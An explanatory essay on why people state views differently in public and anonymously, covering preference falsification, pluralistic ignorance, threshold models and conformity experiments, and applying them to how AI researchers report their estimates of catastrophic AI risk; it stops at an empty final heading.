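# What differences between anonymous and public statements reveal about conformity, and about agreement among AI researchers on risk

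## What is a gap between private and public belief?

People sometimes state one view under their own name and another anonymously. Social scientists have studied such differences for about a century, mostly in politics and everyday group life, and people now ask whether they also occur among experts on artificial intelligence. For example, a researcher who builds AI systems might be asked on a conference panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and say 1%. A month later, the same researcher might answer 10% in an anonymous online survey. Another panellist might say 20% in front of the audience and 5% in the survey.

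A private belief, in this setting, is the probability a person would give with no thought for anyone's reaction. Nobody else can observe it. A public statement is what the person says when listeners know who is speaking. The anonymous–public gap is the difference between what the same population says when nobody can trace the answers and what it says when somebody can. It is a property of groups, for a practical reason: an anonymous form carries no name, so an investigator cannot subtract one person's form from that person's remarks on stage. The investigator can only compare totals or averages:

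gap = average public answer − average anonymous answer

A positive gap means people sound more worried in public than on the form, and a negative gap means they sound less worried. The two panellists' public average is 10.5% and their anonymous average is 7.5%, so the gap is +3 percentage points. One panellist's public figure was 9 points lower than their anonymous one, and the other's was 15 points higher. Averages can hide much of the misstatement when some people understate their worry and others overstate it.

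A gap between what people say in private and in public doesn't show what caused it. The economist Timur Kuran gives an example in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a study of why revolutions take people by surprise. In 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, then in exile, kept announcing that the Iranian monarchy was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. A leader who needs followers has reasons to sound bold in public that have little to do with fear of disapproval.

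### The ladder of exposure

Statements differ in how much they expose the person making them. A signed open letter exposes the signer most, because anyone, including a future employer, can find the name years later. Signing also means accepting someone else's wording. A remark on a panel exposes the speaker a little less, since fewer people hear it and the speaker chooses the words.

A confidential survey offers less privacy than an anonymous one, because the researcher can link each answer to a person but promises not to tell. Econlib described an example in 2025, in which interviewers asked 1,452 American students whether they had ever pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that students who adjust their views to please professors might also adjust their answers to please an academic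 interviewer.

An anonymous survey is meant to remove the link between respondents and their answers, but respondents may doubt that it does. In a small field, a form that asks for country, employer and year of doctorate can identify one person. Indirect questions offer the most privacy because they hide a respondent's answer even from whoever reads the form. In a list experiment, for instance, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, and a random half see one extra, sensitive item.

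People's answers to a survey depend on how exposed they believe they are, whatever the survey's actual safeguards. In *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, Ross and Wang (2025) make the same point about elections, where hidden views come out only if voters trust that the ballot is secret. They add that people who are used to disguising a view will usually disguise it from an investigator too, unless they believe the investigator belongs to their own group. The investigator may therefore be part of the reference audience, the people whose reaction a respondent has in mind when answering.

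Ross and Wang also doubt that people have a purely private opinion beneath what they say in different settings. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat beliefs and preferences as things people attribute to one another, and to themselves, to make sense of behavior. "Private" then means hidden from society at large, though perhaps open among friends. Even if one rejects parts of this philosophy, it points to a problem with questions about AI. A researcher who has never settled on a probability of catastrophe may give one number on a public panel and another on an anonymous form, without either being the real one. It is safer to treat the anonymous answer as a stand-in for private belief, and to say which two levels of privacy are being compared.

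### Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance

The term "preference falsification" comes from Kuran, who set out the idea in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987). He defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference as the one that person conveys to others. People falsify their preferences when they let the two differ under social pressure. Kuran uses a separate term, "knowledge falsification", for misrepresenting what one knows. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Preference Falsification* (2025), applies the older term to beliefs as well as preferences. This wider sense suits a question about risk, because a probability of catastrophe is a belief. In this sense, preference falsification means stating a view other than one's own because of perceived social pressure.

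Pluralistic ignorance is a group's shared mistake about what most of its members privately think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and stresses that only groups can be in this state, because the members' guesses have to be wrong, on average, in the same direction. This distinguishes it from the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. A group can show both. If 60% of its members are worried about something, but the worried members guess that 45% are and the others guess 30%, the worried members' higher guess shows false consensus, and the fact that both guesses are too low shows pluralistic ignorance.

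An early case comes from Allport's student Daniel Katz. Most of the white fraternity members he surveyed said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most voted to keep them out. Those in favour thought they were in the minority. People acted against their own view and misjudged their peers. Because the two often occur together, writers conflate them. Ross and Wang criticise a well-known review article for defining pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm while privately rejecting it, which is closer to preference falsification.

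A hypothetical department of twenty AI researchers shows that each can occur alone. Six of them privately regard AI catastrophe as a serious risk and fourteen do not.

| | Members wrongly guess that most colleagues are worried | Members rightly guess that most colleagues are not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Some members misstate their view** | Both. Eight unworried members claim to be worried because they think colleagues expect it. Fourteen people now sound worried, everyone believes them, and the typical guess is fourteen. | Preference falsification alone. Eight unworried members claim to be worried because a funder sits in on meetings. Everyone knows about the funder, and the typical guess is six. |
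| **Nobody misstates a view** | Pluralistic ignorance alone. Fourteen members used to be worried, and eight have since changed their minds. The subject has not come up again, and the typical guess is still fourteen. | Neither. Members have talked it over frankly, and the typical guess is six. |

Suppose an investigator asks for a show of hands and then holds a secret ballot. In the top row, fourteen hands go up but only six ballots say "worried", a gap of +40 percentage points. In the bottom row, hands and ballots agree. The comparison therefore detects preference falsification but misses pluralistic ignorance. To find the mistake about colleagues, the investigator has to ask members for a second-order belief, that is, a belief about what other people believe, and compare the average guess with the ballot. The department could equally have had fourteen worried members, eight of whom played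 it down, in which case only the sign of the gap would change.

Scholars disagree about whether pluralistic ignorance requires pretending. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) built a mathematical model in which people's attitudes and their guesses about others change at different speeds. This difference alone can produce pluralistic ignorance, even when nobody stays silent or deceives anyone. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen would not call this pluralistic ignorance. In *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, they compare four definitions and choose the strictest, which requires that all members hold a belief, think that everyone else holds the opposite, act against their own belief, and take the others' actions as strong evidence of what those others think.

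Bjerring and colleagues' counterexample is a dormitory of fifty new students who have never met and don't enjoy drinking. Each finds invitations in their room to parties with free alcohol and concludes that the others do enjoy it. Bjerring and colleagues regard this as an ordinary false inference from a stereotype, because nobody's behaviour has misled anybody. They are right about what first made the subject interesting to psychologists. But their definition makes misleading behaviour part of the meaning of the term, so it excludes groups whose members speak honestly and still misjudge one another. The broader definition is more practical for work on experts, since an investigator can establish that the guesses are wrong before knowing why.

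### Compliance and internalization

Pressure from a group can change what people say, what they think, or both. In the early 1950s, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman began to distinguish influence that produces superficial, temporary change from influence that becomes part of a person's own beliefs. In 1958 he defined compliance as accepting influence in the hope of a favourable reaction from another person or group, a definition reproduced in the online reference work TheoryHub. Someone who complies goes along in public without changing their mind. Internalization means coming to believe privately what the group says. Kelman also described identification, in which people take on a view as part of their tie to a person or group they value.

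A new PhD who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% might join a laboratory where everyone says 20%. If the newcomer merely complies, they will say 20% at lunch but still answer 3% anonymously. If they internalize the laboratory's view, they will give 20% in both settings after a year or two. The gap will have closed, even though the group has influenced them more deeply. The same happens in reverse to a newcomer who starts at 20% in a laboratory where people laugh at the idea. Compliance can also turn into internalization. Ross and Wang, following Kuran, note that people who keep professing a view sometimes shift their private opinion to match it, which spares them the strain of being insincere.

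### Lying, silence, softening and emphasis

People can hide a view in milder ways than lying. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% and says it is 1% is lying. One who says "a few percent, perhaps" is softening their view with a vaguer, lower figure, and one who says "quite possibly one in five" might be doing the same with a higher figure. Researchers can also stay silent, by passing the microphone along, leaving a survey question blank or not signing a letter. Selective emphasis is harder to identify. A researcher who spends five minutes on new medicines, or five minutes on extinction, may say only true things and still mislead the audience about what they think.

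Gavrilets and colleagues keep silence and falsification apart in their model by giving each person three options: speak for the view they hold, speak for the view they oppose, or abstain. What observers see is an average over those who speak,

visible opinion = (number speaking for − number speaking against) ÷ number speaking

so abstainers drop out. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe and 40 are not. If all of them speak, visible opinion is (60 − 40) ÷ 100, or +0.2, a modest lean towards worry. If 40 of the worried ones keep quiet, it becomes (20 − 40) ÷ 60, about −0.33, and the field looks mostly unworried. Nobody has said anything false. Swap the labels, and silence among the unworried makes worry look more common than it is.

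Comparing public and anonymous answers can detect lying and softening, because both change the number a person reports. It can detect silence only if the investigator counts the people who gave no public answer, and even then a missing signature has many possible causes, such as dislike of the letter's wording or a missed email. Emphasis may leave no number to compare. Kuran supposes that people feel more discomfort the further their stated view is from their private one. If he is right, softening should be easier than outright lying, and many individual misstatements will be small.

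### Two suspicions about AI researchers

Disagreement about AI risk is partly disagreement about what other experts really think. Some critics suspect that concern about catastrophe is group conformity, with people in certain laboratories and social circles giving high estimates of the risk in order to seem serious. Some of those who are worried suspect that colleagues hide how worried they are, because they fear sounding like cranks, embarrassing an employer or inviting regulation. The gap is the worry researchers express in public minus the worry they express anonymously, so it is positive if the critics are right and negative if the worried are right.

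Each prediction holds only for compliance. Critics who think researchers have sincerely absorbed their circle's fears should expect no gap, and so should anyone who thinks researchers have sincerely talked themselves out of being afraid. The two predictions could also be correct about different workplaces, and the opposite gaps might then average close to zero across the field.

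## How do such gaps arise, and why do they last?

Timur Kuran's explanation begins with one person deciding what to say. In 1987 Kuran modelled a vote in which everyone can see everyone else's choice, and found that a policy with few private supporters could still win strong public support. In his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a speaker weighs the outcome they would like, the effect on their reputation, and the value they place on speaking their mind. An AI researcher on a panel might care about whether governments regulate AI, about what colleagues will think, and about being honest.

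In his 1989 article on revolutions, Kuran leaves the political outcome out of a citizen's decision about what to say in public. One citizen among millions has almost no influence on what a country decides, so even a citizen who cares deeply about the result weighs only reputation and honesty.

This simplification works less well for small groups. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, points out that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may decide the matter. They may exaggerate or tone down their views to influence the result, even if this does some harm to their reputation. For example, a famous AI researcher advising a parliamentary committee might overstate the risk to bring about regulation, or understate it to prevent regulation.

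### The point at which each person speaks

Kuran places opinions on a line from 0, the accepted view, to 1, the opposing view. A person's private position on this line is x, and S is the share of the group that they expect to support the opposing view in public. Each camp rewards its own supporters with company, approval and a sense of importance, and a bigger camp has more to give. People weigh these rewards against the discomfort of misstating their view, and speak for the opposing view if

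F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F is the reputational reward from the opposing camp, f is the reward from the accepted camp, and N is the value of integrity, which rises as the stated view gets closer to the private one. As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls. The person's threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal.

In a simple version, each camp's reward equals its share of the group, and the reward for integrity equals the closeness between the stated and private views. Someone with private position x then speaks when public support S satisfies S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), or S > 1 − x. A person at 0.9 speaks once public support passes 10%, and a person at 0.6 waits until it passes 40%. If integrity mattered half as much to the person at 0.9, they would wait until support passed 30%, so two people with the same private view can behave differently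 in public.

### Ten people and one changed threshold

Consider a laboratory where ten people privately reject the accepted view of AI risk. The accepted view could be that the danger is grave or that it is negligible, since the arithmetic is the same. Each person has a threshold, expressed here as the number of others who must speak first. The thresholds are

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. That makes one speaker, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Two speakers are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

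If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still speak, but no one would follow, because everyone else needs at least two speakers. An anonymous survey would find ten dissenters in both versions of the laboratory, but the number who dissent publicly would fall from ten to one. The gap would grow from zero to 90 percentage points even though the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how much pressure people feel.

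The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced this example in 1978, using a hundred people. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule. For a chain to reach everyone in a group of N people, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less, for every L from 0 to N − 1. The altered laboratory doesn't meet this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. The rule also explains how an eager group can stay silent. If a hundred people all have a threshold of 1, nobody goes first. A hundred people with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 will all act, although they are far more reluctant on average.

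### Sudden shifts and surprise

Kuran uses this reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Private discontent can grow for years without changing what anyone says in public, because each person is still below their threshold. In one of Kuran's numerical examples, people go back to supporting the government if they expect fewer than 20% to oppose it, but if they expect more, the opposition grows until it includes everyone. A small event can therefore have a huge effect or none, depending on thresholds that nobody can see. Kuran gave the same explanation in *Now out of Never* (1991) for the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989.

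Public opinion can also shift further than private opinion. In Kuran's example, everybody eventually supports the opposition, including people who privately prefer the old order. Many of those who marched against the Shah had done well under his rule and had much to lose from a religious state. If AI researchers suddenly began to voice alarm, or suddenly stopped, some of them might be hiding their views for the first time.

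Group size partly determines how predictable such shifts are. Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let their simulated people sometimes speak too early or fall silent again, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew thresholds at random from a population where the average person waits for 25% of the group to speak first. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups of 100 people reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With errors, these groups converged on full participation, because eventually enough people spoke by accident to prompt others who had been waiting. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. If real researchers behave like this, it is harder to predict whether people in a small laboratory will start speaking openly than whether people in a large field will.

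The historical evidence for Kuran's theory has a weakness. As Ross and Wang describe the argument, a rapid change shows that people had been hiding their views. But opinion can also change quickly because people are sincerely persuaded or want to be on the winning side. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what people privately wanted before the change.

### A laboratory test

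Experimenters can solve this problem by assigning people their preferences. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) paid 288 students to play a game in groups of twelve. In each round, each student learned privately from a computer whether they were an "X-type" or a "Y-type". The students then chose X or Y, and everyone saw how many had chosen each. All twelve began as X-types. Over the game's twenty rounds, they became Y-types, at most one per round, and never changed back.

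A student who chose the option matching their type earned $9 times the share of the group making the same choice. The mismatched option paid $3 times that share in the low-pressure groups and $6.43 times that share in the high-pressure groups. A Y-type who chose Y while everyone else chose X would therefore earn $0.75, but choosing X too would earn them $3 under low pressure or $6.43 under high pressure.

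Students chose against their type in 9% to 11% of decisions under low pressure and 24% to 31% under high pressure. High pressure also delayed the switch to Y and then made it abrupt, much as Kuran's theory would suggest. In the second of the two games each group played, it took an average of 6 to 7.5 rounds under low pressure for a quarter of the group to choose Y, and about 11 under high pressure. The rest then took 4 to 4.5 rounds to switch under low pressure, but only 1 to 2 under high pressure.

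Two of the twelve high-pressure groups kept choosing X almost without exception through both games, even after every member had become a Y-type and all of them would have earned more by switching together. Duffy and Lafky show that rewards for matching others are enough to keep a group making a choice that every member dislikes. However, their students were responding to payments and had no convictions or colleagues at stake, so the experiment can't show how often real groups get stuck.

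### Hiding the reasons as well as the view

People find it hard to defend an opinion they don't hold by saying what they actually know. In his 1995 book, Kuran argues that people who misstate their views therefore usually misrepresent their knowledge too, which he calls knowledge falsification. A researcher who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, partly because of a worrying test result, can't easily say 2% in public and then describe the test. One who privately puts it at 2% because a safety method worked well can't easily mention that success while claiming 15% in public. In both cases the audience hears a misleading number and misses a piece of evidence.

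Kuran thinks a false consensus can outlast the pressure that created it, because newcomers hear only the arguments that their seniors felt safe to make. After enough turnover, people sincerely hold the accepted view because they have never heard the objections to it. An anonymous survey would then find no gap, even though the group's opinion would still be partly the result of people having withheld evidence. Such a consensus is most likely to last where people rely on others for information and can't check claims against their own experience.

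People may also adopt a group's view for better reasons. Rasmusen gives the example of diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgment more than their own. He complains that Kuran never fully fits this kind of learning into his theory. This omission matters for AI risk because a researcher whose risk estimate rises from 3% to 10% after talking to well-informed colleagues may be neither conforming nor pretending.

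### Misreading other people

Gaps can also last because people misjudge one another, as the fraternity members in Katz and Allport's work did. The best-known later studies of pluralistic ignorance are by psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who published *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* in 1993.

In Prentice and Miller's first study, 132 Princeton undergraduates rated how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was, on a scale from 1 to 11. On average, they rated themselves at 5.3 and the average student at 7.0. Women rated their own comfort lower than men did (4.7 against 6.0), but both put the average student at about 7. Prentice and Miller's explanation is that students knew their own ease at parties was partly an act, but took everyone else's at face value.

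In a further study, Prentice and Miller questioned students early and late in the autumn term. Over the term, the men's own comfort with drinking moved towards what they believed was the norm, but the women's did not. The men may have been coming to sincerely hold an attitude they had wrongly attributed to their peers. Students who believed their views on a campus ban on beer kegs differed from those of other students also felt more alienated from the university.

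These ratings are self-reports. Some students may have understated how comfortable they were to look responsible, which would widen the difference between their own rating and the average student's. The results also don't necessarily apply to experts, whose guesses about colleagues need to be measured separately.

Such mistakes can last because nobody has much reason to discuss them. Ross and Wang cite 2018 research which found that binge drinking among American students had gradually declined, as had students' estimates of how common it was, but the estimates were still wrong.

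### Enforcing a norm one rejects

People sometimes punish others for breaking a norm that they dislike too. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy simulated this in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005). In their model, a few fanatics support a norm that the large majority opposes, and each person decides whether to obey it and whether to press others to do so. The norm never took over when everyone could see the whole population, but when people could see only their immediate neighbours, a few fanatics could create a local appearance of support, which then spread. Adding a few ties between distant parts of the network made this less likely, because people could see beyond their neighbours.

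Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy looked for the same behaviour in people in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). In two experiments, one about wine and one about an academic text, they put participants under social pressure to go along with a group's poor judgment. Those who gave in then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed. Participants who rated that person privately were kinder. In a third study, observers took enforcement as a sign that the enforcer truly believed in the norm.

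This gives people who are pretending a reason to criticise honest dissenters. A researcher who is privately unworried about AI might rebuke a colleague for complacency, and one who is privately worried might mock a colleague for alarmism. Listeners then have more evidence that the accepted view is sincere and more reason to keep quiet. The experiments involved brief, low-stakes encounters, so they show that people do this, but not how common it is in a profession.

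### The spiral of silence

In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory she called the spiral of silence. In this theory, people constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground, and those who think theirs are losing ground keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes their side look weaker, which leads more of them to keep quiet.

Studies have found that people are only slightly more willing to express an opinion when they think others share it. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived support and willingness to speak. This means perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness. The link was stronger when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly.

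The average effect is too small to support a general claim that people who feel outnumbered fall silent, though the effect could still be stronger among close colleagues. Small effects can also matter in a chain, as the ten-person example shows, but only if they affect the person whose turn comes next. Anyone who thinks silence has distorted a particular debate therefore needs evidence from that debate.

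### Where the accounts make different predictions

Several of these processes can operate in one laboratory, but they would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Public and anonymous answers | Guesses about colleagues | If everyone learned what colleagues privately think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for one's reputation | Differ | May be accurate | People speak up if they feared colleagues, but not if they feared an employer or funder |
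| Pluralistic ignorance | Differ only if the mistake affects what people say | Wrong | Guesses improve, and behaviour may follow |
| False enforcement | Differ, even among people who criticise dissenters | Probably wrong, because the criticism looks sincere | Criticism becomes less convincing |
| Spiral of silence | More people decline to answer in public | Wrong, because the quieter side looks smaller | The quieter side speaks more if it is larger than it thought |
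| Learning from colleagues | Match | May be accurate | Some people change their private view too |

The speed of change is a less reliable clue to why a gap existed. Ross and Wang associate preference falsification with sudden change, and pluralistic ignorance with slow change unless a trusted source corrects people's mistake about what others think. But Duffy and Lafky's low-pressure groups changed gradually even though some members had been hiding their preferences. So if AI researchers' public statements changed slowly, some researchers could still have been hiding their views under mild pressure.

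Duffy and Lafky also tested whether uncertainty about other people's preferences causes delay. In half of their groups, exactly one student's preference changed to Y each round until everyone preferred Y. In the other half, there was a 75% chance of such a change each round, so students couldn't be sure how many others now preferred Y. These groups switched later, but only because their members' preferences changed more slowly. For any given number of students who preferred Y, uncertainty made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that pluralistic ignorance doesn't cause delay, because the students knew the odds and could make a good guess at how many others preferred Y. Prentice and Miller's students had no such information about one another.

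## What does a gap prove about conformity?

The obvious way to test for conformity is to let people answer privately and see whether their answers change. The psychologist Solomon Asch did this in the 1950s, in a variation on his line-matching experiments. Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) describes 123 male students who each joined a group for what seemed to be a simple test of visual judgement. Group members took turns calling out which of three lines matched a fourth, and the student spoke second to last. Everyone else was working for Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

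Students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's were wrong on 0.7% of these rounds. Students in the group were wrong on 36.8%, although about a quarter of them never gave in. For the variation, Asch had 14 other students arrive late. The experimenter made an excuse for having them write down their answers while the rest of the group kept calling theirs out. These students were wrong on 12.5% of the rounds.

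The gap between spoken and written answers is 24.3 percentage points, but the group's total effect, measured against students who heard no one else's answers, is 36.1 points. An investigator who knew only the spoken and written figures would have missed about a third of that effect.

That third may include some compliance, because the written answers weren't fully private. All but one of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. They said this hadn't affected them, but Asch gave that little weight because he had found that people greatly underestimate how much their independence depends on circumstances. The variation also had too few students to establish statistically that written answers differed from spoken ones, though Asch thought the data plainly showed a difference. Researchers who repeated the main experiment after the 1950s found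 somewhat less conformity in North America but still a considerable amount, according to a textbook section, Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*.

### Fitting in and learning from others

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) proposed that two kinds of influence operate in experiments like Asch's. Normative influence leads people to go along with what others expect of them, while under informational influence they treat other people's judgements as evidence about the facts. Someone who sees three strangers agree about the length of a line may sincerely wonder whether they have misjudged it, and so may copy a wrong answer even when nobody else will hear theirs.

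Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested this with 101 students in New York. Some sat face to face with three people working for the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and watched lights that supposedly showed what three other participants had chosen. Each student made 36 judgements, and the three other answers were unanimously wrong on 24 of them.

| Condition | Average number of errors copied from the others |
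|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

Asch's students averaged less than one error when they judged alone. Measured against that baseline, anonymity removed only about a sixth of the group's influence in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, compared with about two thirds in Asch's variation. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people were using the others' answers as evidence. They also admitted that many students didn't realize their answers were anonymous, so fear of disapproval may explain part of the remaining influence.

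The prize makes the result harder to interpret. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, and students offered this prize made twice as many errors as equally anonymous students who weren't. Seven of the 15 students offered the prize mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members of their group, and none of the students without a prize did. People can evidently feel bound to a group that can't identify them, so an anonymous form may not stop them from feeling disloyal.

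By contrast, students who wrote their own judgement on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers made a third fewer errors, even though they wiped the pad clean each time and knew that nobody else would read it.

People also relied on the group more when the truth was harder to see. Deutsch and Gerard's students copied more errors when they judged the lines from memory. In another of Asch's variations, students erred on 57% of rounds when the majority was wrong about a difference of a quarter of an inch, and on 26% when the difference was three quarters of an inch. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, so experts might rely on one another even more. But Deutsch and Gerard suspected, without testing it, that people give less weight to others' judgements when they think the question is hard for everyone.

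### What privacy leaves in place

These experiments suggest a simple way to write down what the comparison measures, if nothing changes except who can see the answer:

public answer = independent view + absorbed influence + compliance

anonymous answer = independent view + absorbed influence

Subtracting what people say anonymously from what they say publicly leaves only compliance. Views they have sincerely adopted from their group appear in both, so they cancel out.

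Suppose a researcher would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% based on the evidence alone. After a year among worried colleagues, they privately believe 12% and say 15% on stage. The group has raised their public figure by 10 points, but the gap (the public figure minus the private one) is only 3. Another researcher might start at 15%, come down to 8% among unworried colleagues and say 5% on stage. The group has lowered that researcher's public figure by 10 points, and the gap is −3.

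Absorbed influence includes internalization and deference, in which people trust someone's judgement without necessarily following the reasons. Experts defer too. In an experiment reported by Evonomics, economists agreed less with a statement when the researchers attributed it to a less mainstream figure, although 82% of them said that only a statement's content should matter. People who don't notice their own deference can't correct for it on an anonymous form.

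A group can also become unanimous through recruitment. A laboratory might have ten places and twenty applicants, ten of whom put the risk at 20% and ten at 2%. Its average estimate will be 20% if it hires only the worried applicants and 2% if it hires only the unworried ones, and in either case the anonymous and public averages will match. Nobody has pretended or changed their mind, but the agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the hiring guaranteed that they would agree. People also sort themselves this way when they choose where to apply and when to resign.

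A zero gap is therefore evidence against compliance, but the group's members may still have conformed in the wider sense, by adopting other people's views as their own. Views adopted this way aren't necessarily wrong, but the members' agreement is weaker evidence if they all got their opinion from the same person.

### Other reasons for a gap

People can also answer differently in public and anonymously without conforming. Leaders may exaggerate to win followers, as Khomeini did, and there are several more ordinary reasons.

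A gap can come from tact, when speakers change what they say in public to spare their listeners' feelings. A researcher who thinks catastrophe fairly likely might avoid giving a number to a room of schoolchildren, and one who thinks the danger negligible might soften that view in front of people who have spent years campaigning about it. Tact is hard to separate from protecting one's own reputation, since tactless speakers lose friends, but a tactful person would behave the same way in front of an audience they never expected to meet again.

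Confidentiality can create a gap between anonymous and public statements without any conformity. An employee who has promised not to reveal an unpublished test result may sound too calm in public if the result was alarming, or too worried if it was reassuring. The promise would hold even if every colleague shared the employee's view. An investigator could check whether the gap is larger among people with access to confidential results.

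People may publicly support a policy they think is feasible rather than the one they would most like. One researcher might want a worldwide halt to AI development but campaign for compulsory testing because governments might accept it. Another might want no new rules but support compulsory testing to prevent something stricter. The two could sign the same letter, then give opposite answers on an anonymous form about their ideal policy. Neither would have misstated a belief, unless the letter described testing as the signatories' ideal policy.

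**Careless or expressive answers.** Anonymity removes some of the reasons to be careful. Suppose everyone in a survey privately puts the risk at 5%, but one respondent in ten rushes through and ticks 50%. The anonymous average is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%. If everyone says 5% in public, people seem to be hiding 4.5 points of worry that nobody has. Other respondents may answer expressively, choosing 99% to protest against AI companies or 0% to mock the question.

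Political scientists who study authoritarian states face a similar problem. They often look for preference falsification by comparing answers to sensitive and less sensitive questions. In *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, Baik and Shen (2025) warn that inconsistent answers can come from inattention, or from people who sincerely support a government on one issue and oppose it on another. They add that someone who answers consistently may be hiding their opinion every time.

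A gap between public and anonymous answers can arise without conformity if the two settings ask different questions. A researcher's own arguments might point to a 30% risk, while colleagues whose judgement they trust as much as their own say 6%. Averaging the two gives 18%. The researcher might sincerely say 30% on a panel that asks how they see the problem, and 18% on an anonymous form that asks for their best overall estimate. The public answer would then be 12 points higher than the anonymous one, or 12 points lower if the questions were swapped. Asking both questions in both settings would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the setting.

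### Four differences inside one gap

Many comparisons of public and anonymous answers change several things at once. The people who speak in public may not be typical of their field. Morales and Samahita note that people sometimes prefer to say nothing than to misstate a view, so the public speakers are partly self-selected. The question may have different wording, and months or years may separate the two sets of answers. The observed gap is then a sum:

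observed gap = difference in people + difference in question + difference in date + effect of exposure

In an invented example, an anonymous survey of a whole field gives an average risk estimate of 10%, and a set of public statements averages 25%. The 15-point gap looks like strong evidence that people exaggerate their worry in public. Suppose an investigator could get from the survey to the statements by changing one thing at a time.

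| Who answers, what, when and how | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field, asked about extinction, in 2024, anonymously | 10% | |
| Only those who speak publicly | 16% | +6 (people) |
| The same speakers, asked about any catastrophe that kills millions | 20% | +4 (question) |
| The same speakers and question, in 2026 | 22% | +2 (date) |
| The same speakers, question and year, under their own names | 25% | +3 (exposure) |

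Exposure accounts for only 3 of the 15 points. Investigators usually have just the first and last rows and have to guess at the ones between, as when they compare an open letter about AI with an anonymous survey.

These differences can also hide an effect. If the public average were 10% instead of 25%, the observed gap would be zero. But the first three changes would still add 12 points, so exposure must have lowered the speakers' answers by 12 points, meaning that they greatly understated their worry.

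The size of each part can depend on the order in which the investigator makes the changes. People who never speak in public might fear exposure more than those who do, so putting names on the whole field's answers could have a much larger effect than the 3 points in the table. An investigator therefore has to say for which people they are measuring the effect of exposure.

### Choosing by chance who answers in public

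In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2021), the economist Luca Braghieri avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to two groups. He assured one group of complete anonymity and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers together with their names. Both groups rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on sensitive topics such as removing Confederate statues and using trigger warnings in class.

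Braghieri could observe only one of each student's two possible answers to a statement, the public one or the anonymous one. But random assignment gave the two groups roughly the same mix of politics, candour and carelessness, and both groups answered the same questions at the same time. Apart from chance, then, the gap between their average answers is the average effect of exposure.

The public group's answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) The effects were smaller in two later rounds, one of them at the university's San Diego campus, which brought the total to 1,699 students. Across all three rounds, exposure moved the average answer to individual sensitive statements by 0.11 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-10 scale. It made almost no difference on neutral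 topics such as school uniforms and import tariffs, which suggests the public group wasn't simply answering more carefully.

Students' own accounts make self-censorship sound like a bigger problem. In interviews quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American law blog, 78% of students said they censored themselves about gender identity and 72% about politics. These percentages measure how many students say they hold back, while Braghieri's experiment measures how much their answers change on average. The two results are compatible because many students can hold back a little, or only now and then, without moving the average much.

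The average also hides differences between students. In the first round, moderates and conservatives adjusted their answers more than liberals did, and the difference of opinion between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public. The public answers therefore made the campus look more united than it was.

### Distortion and lost information

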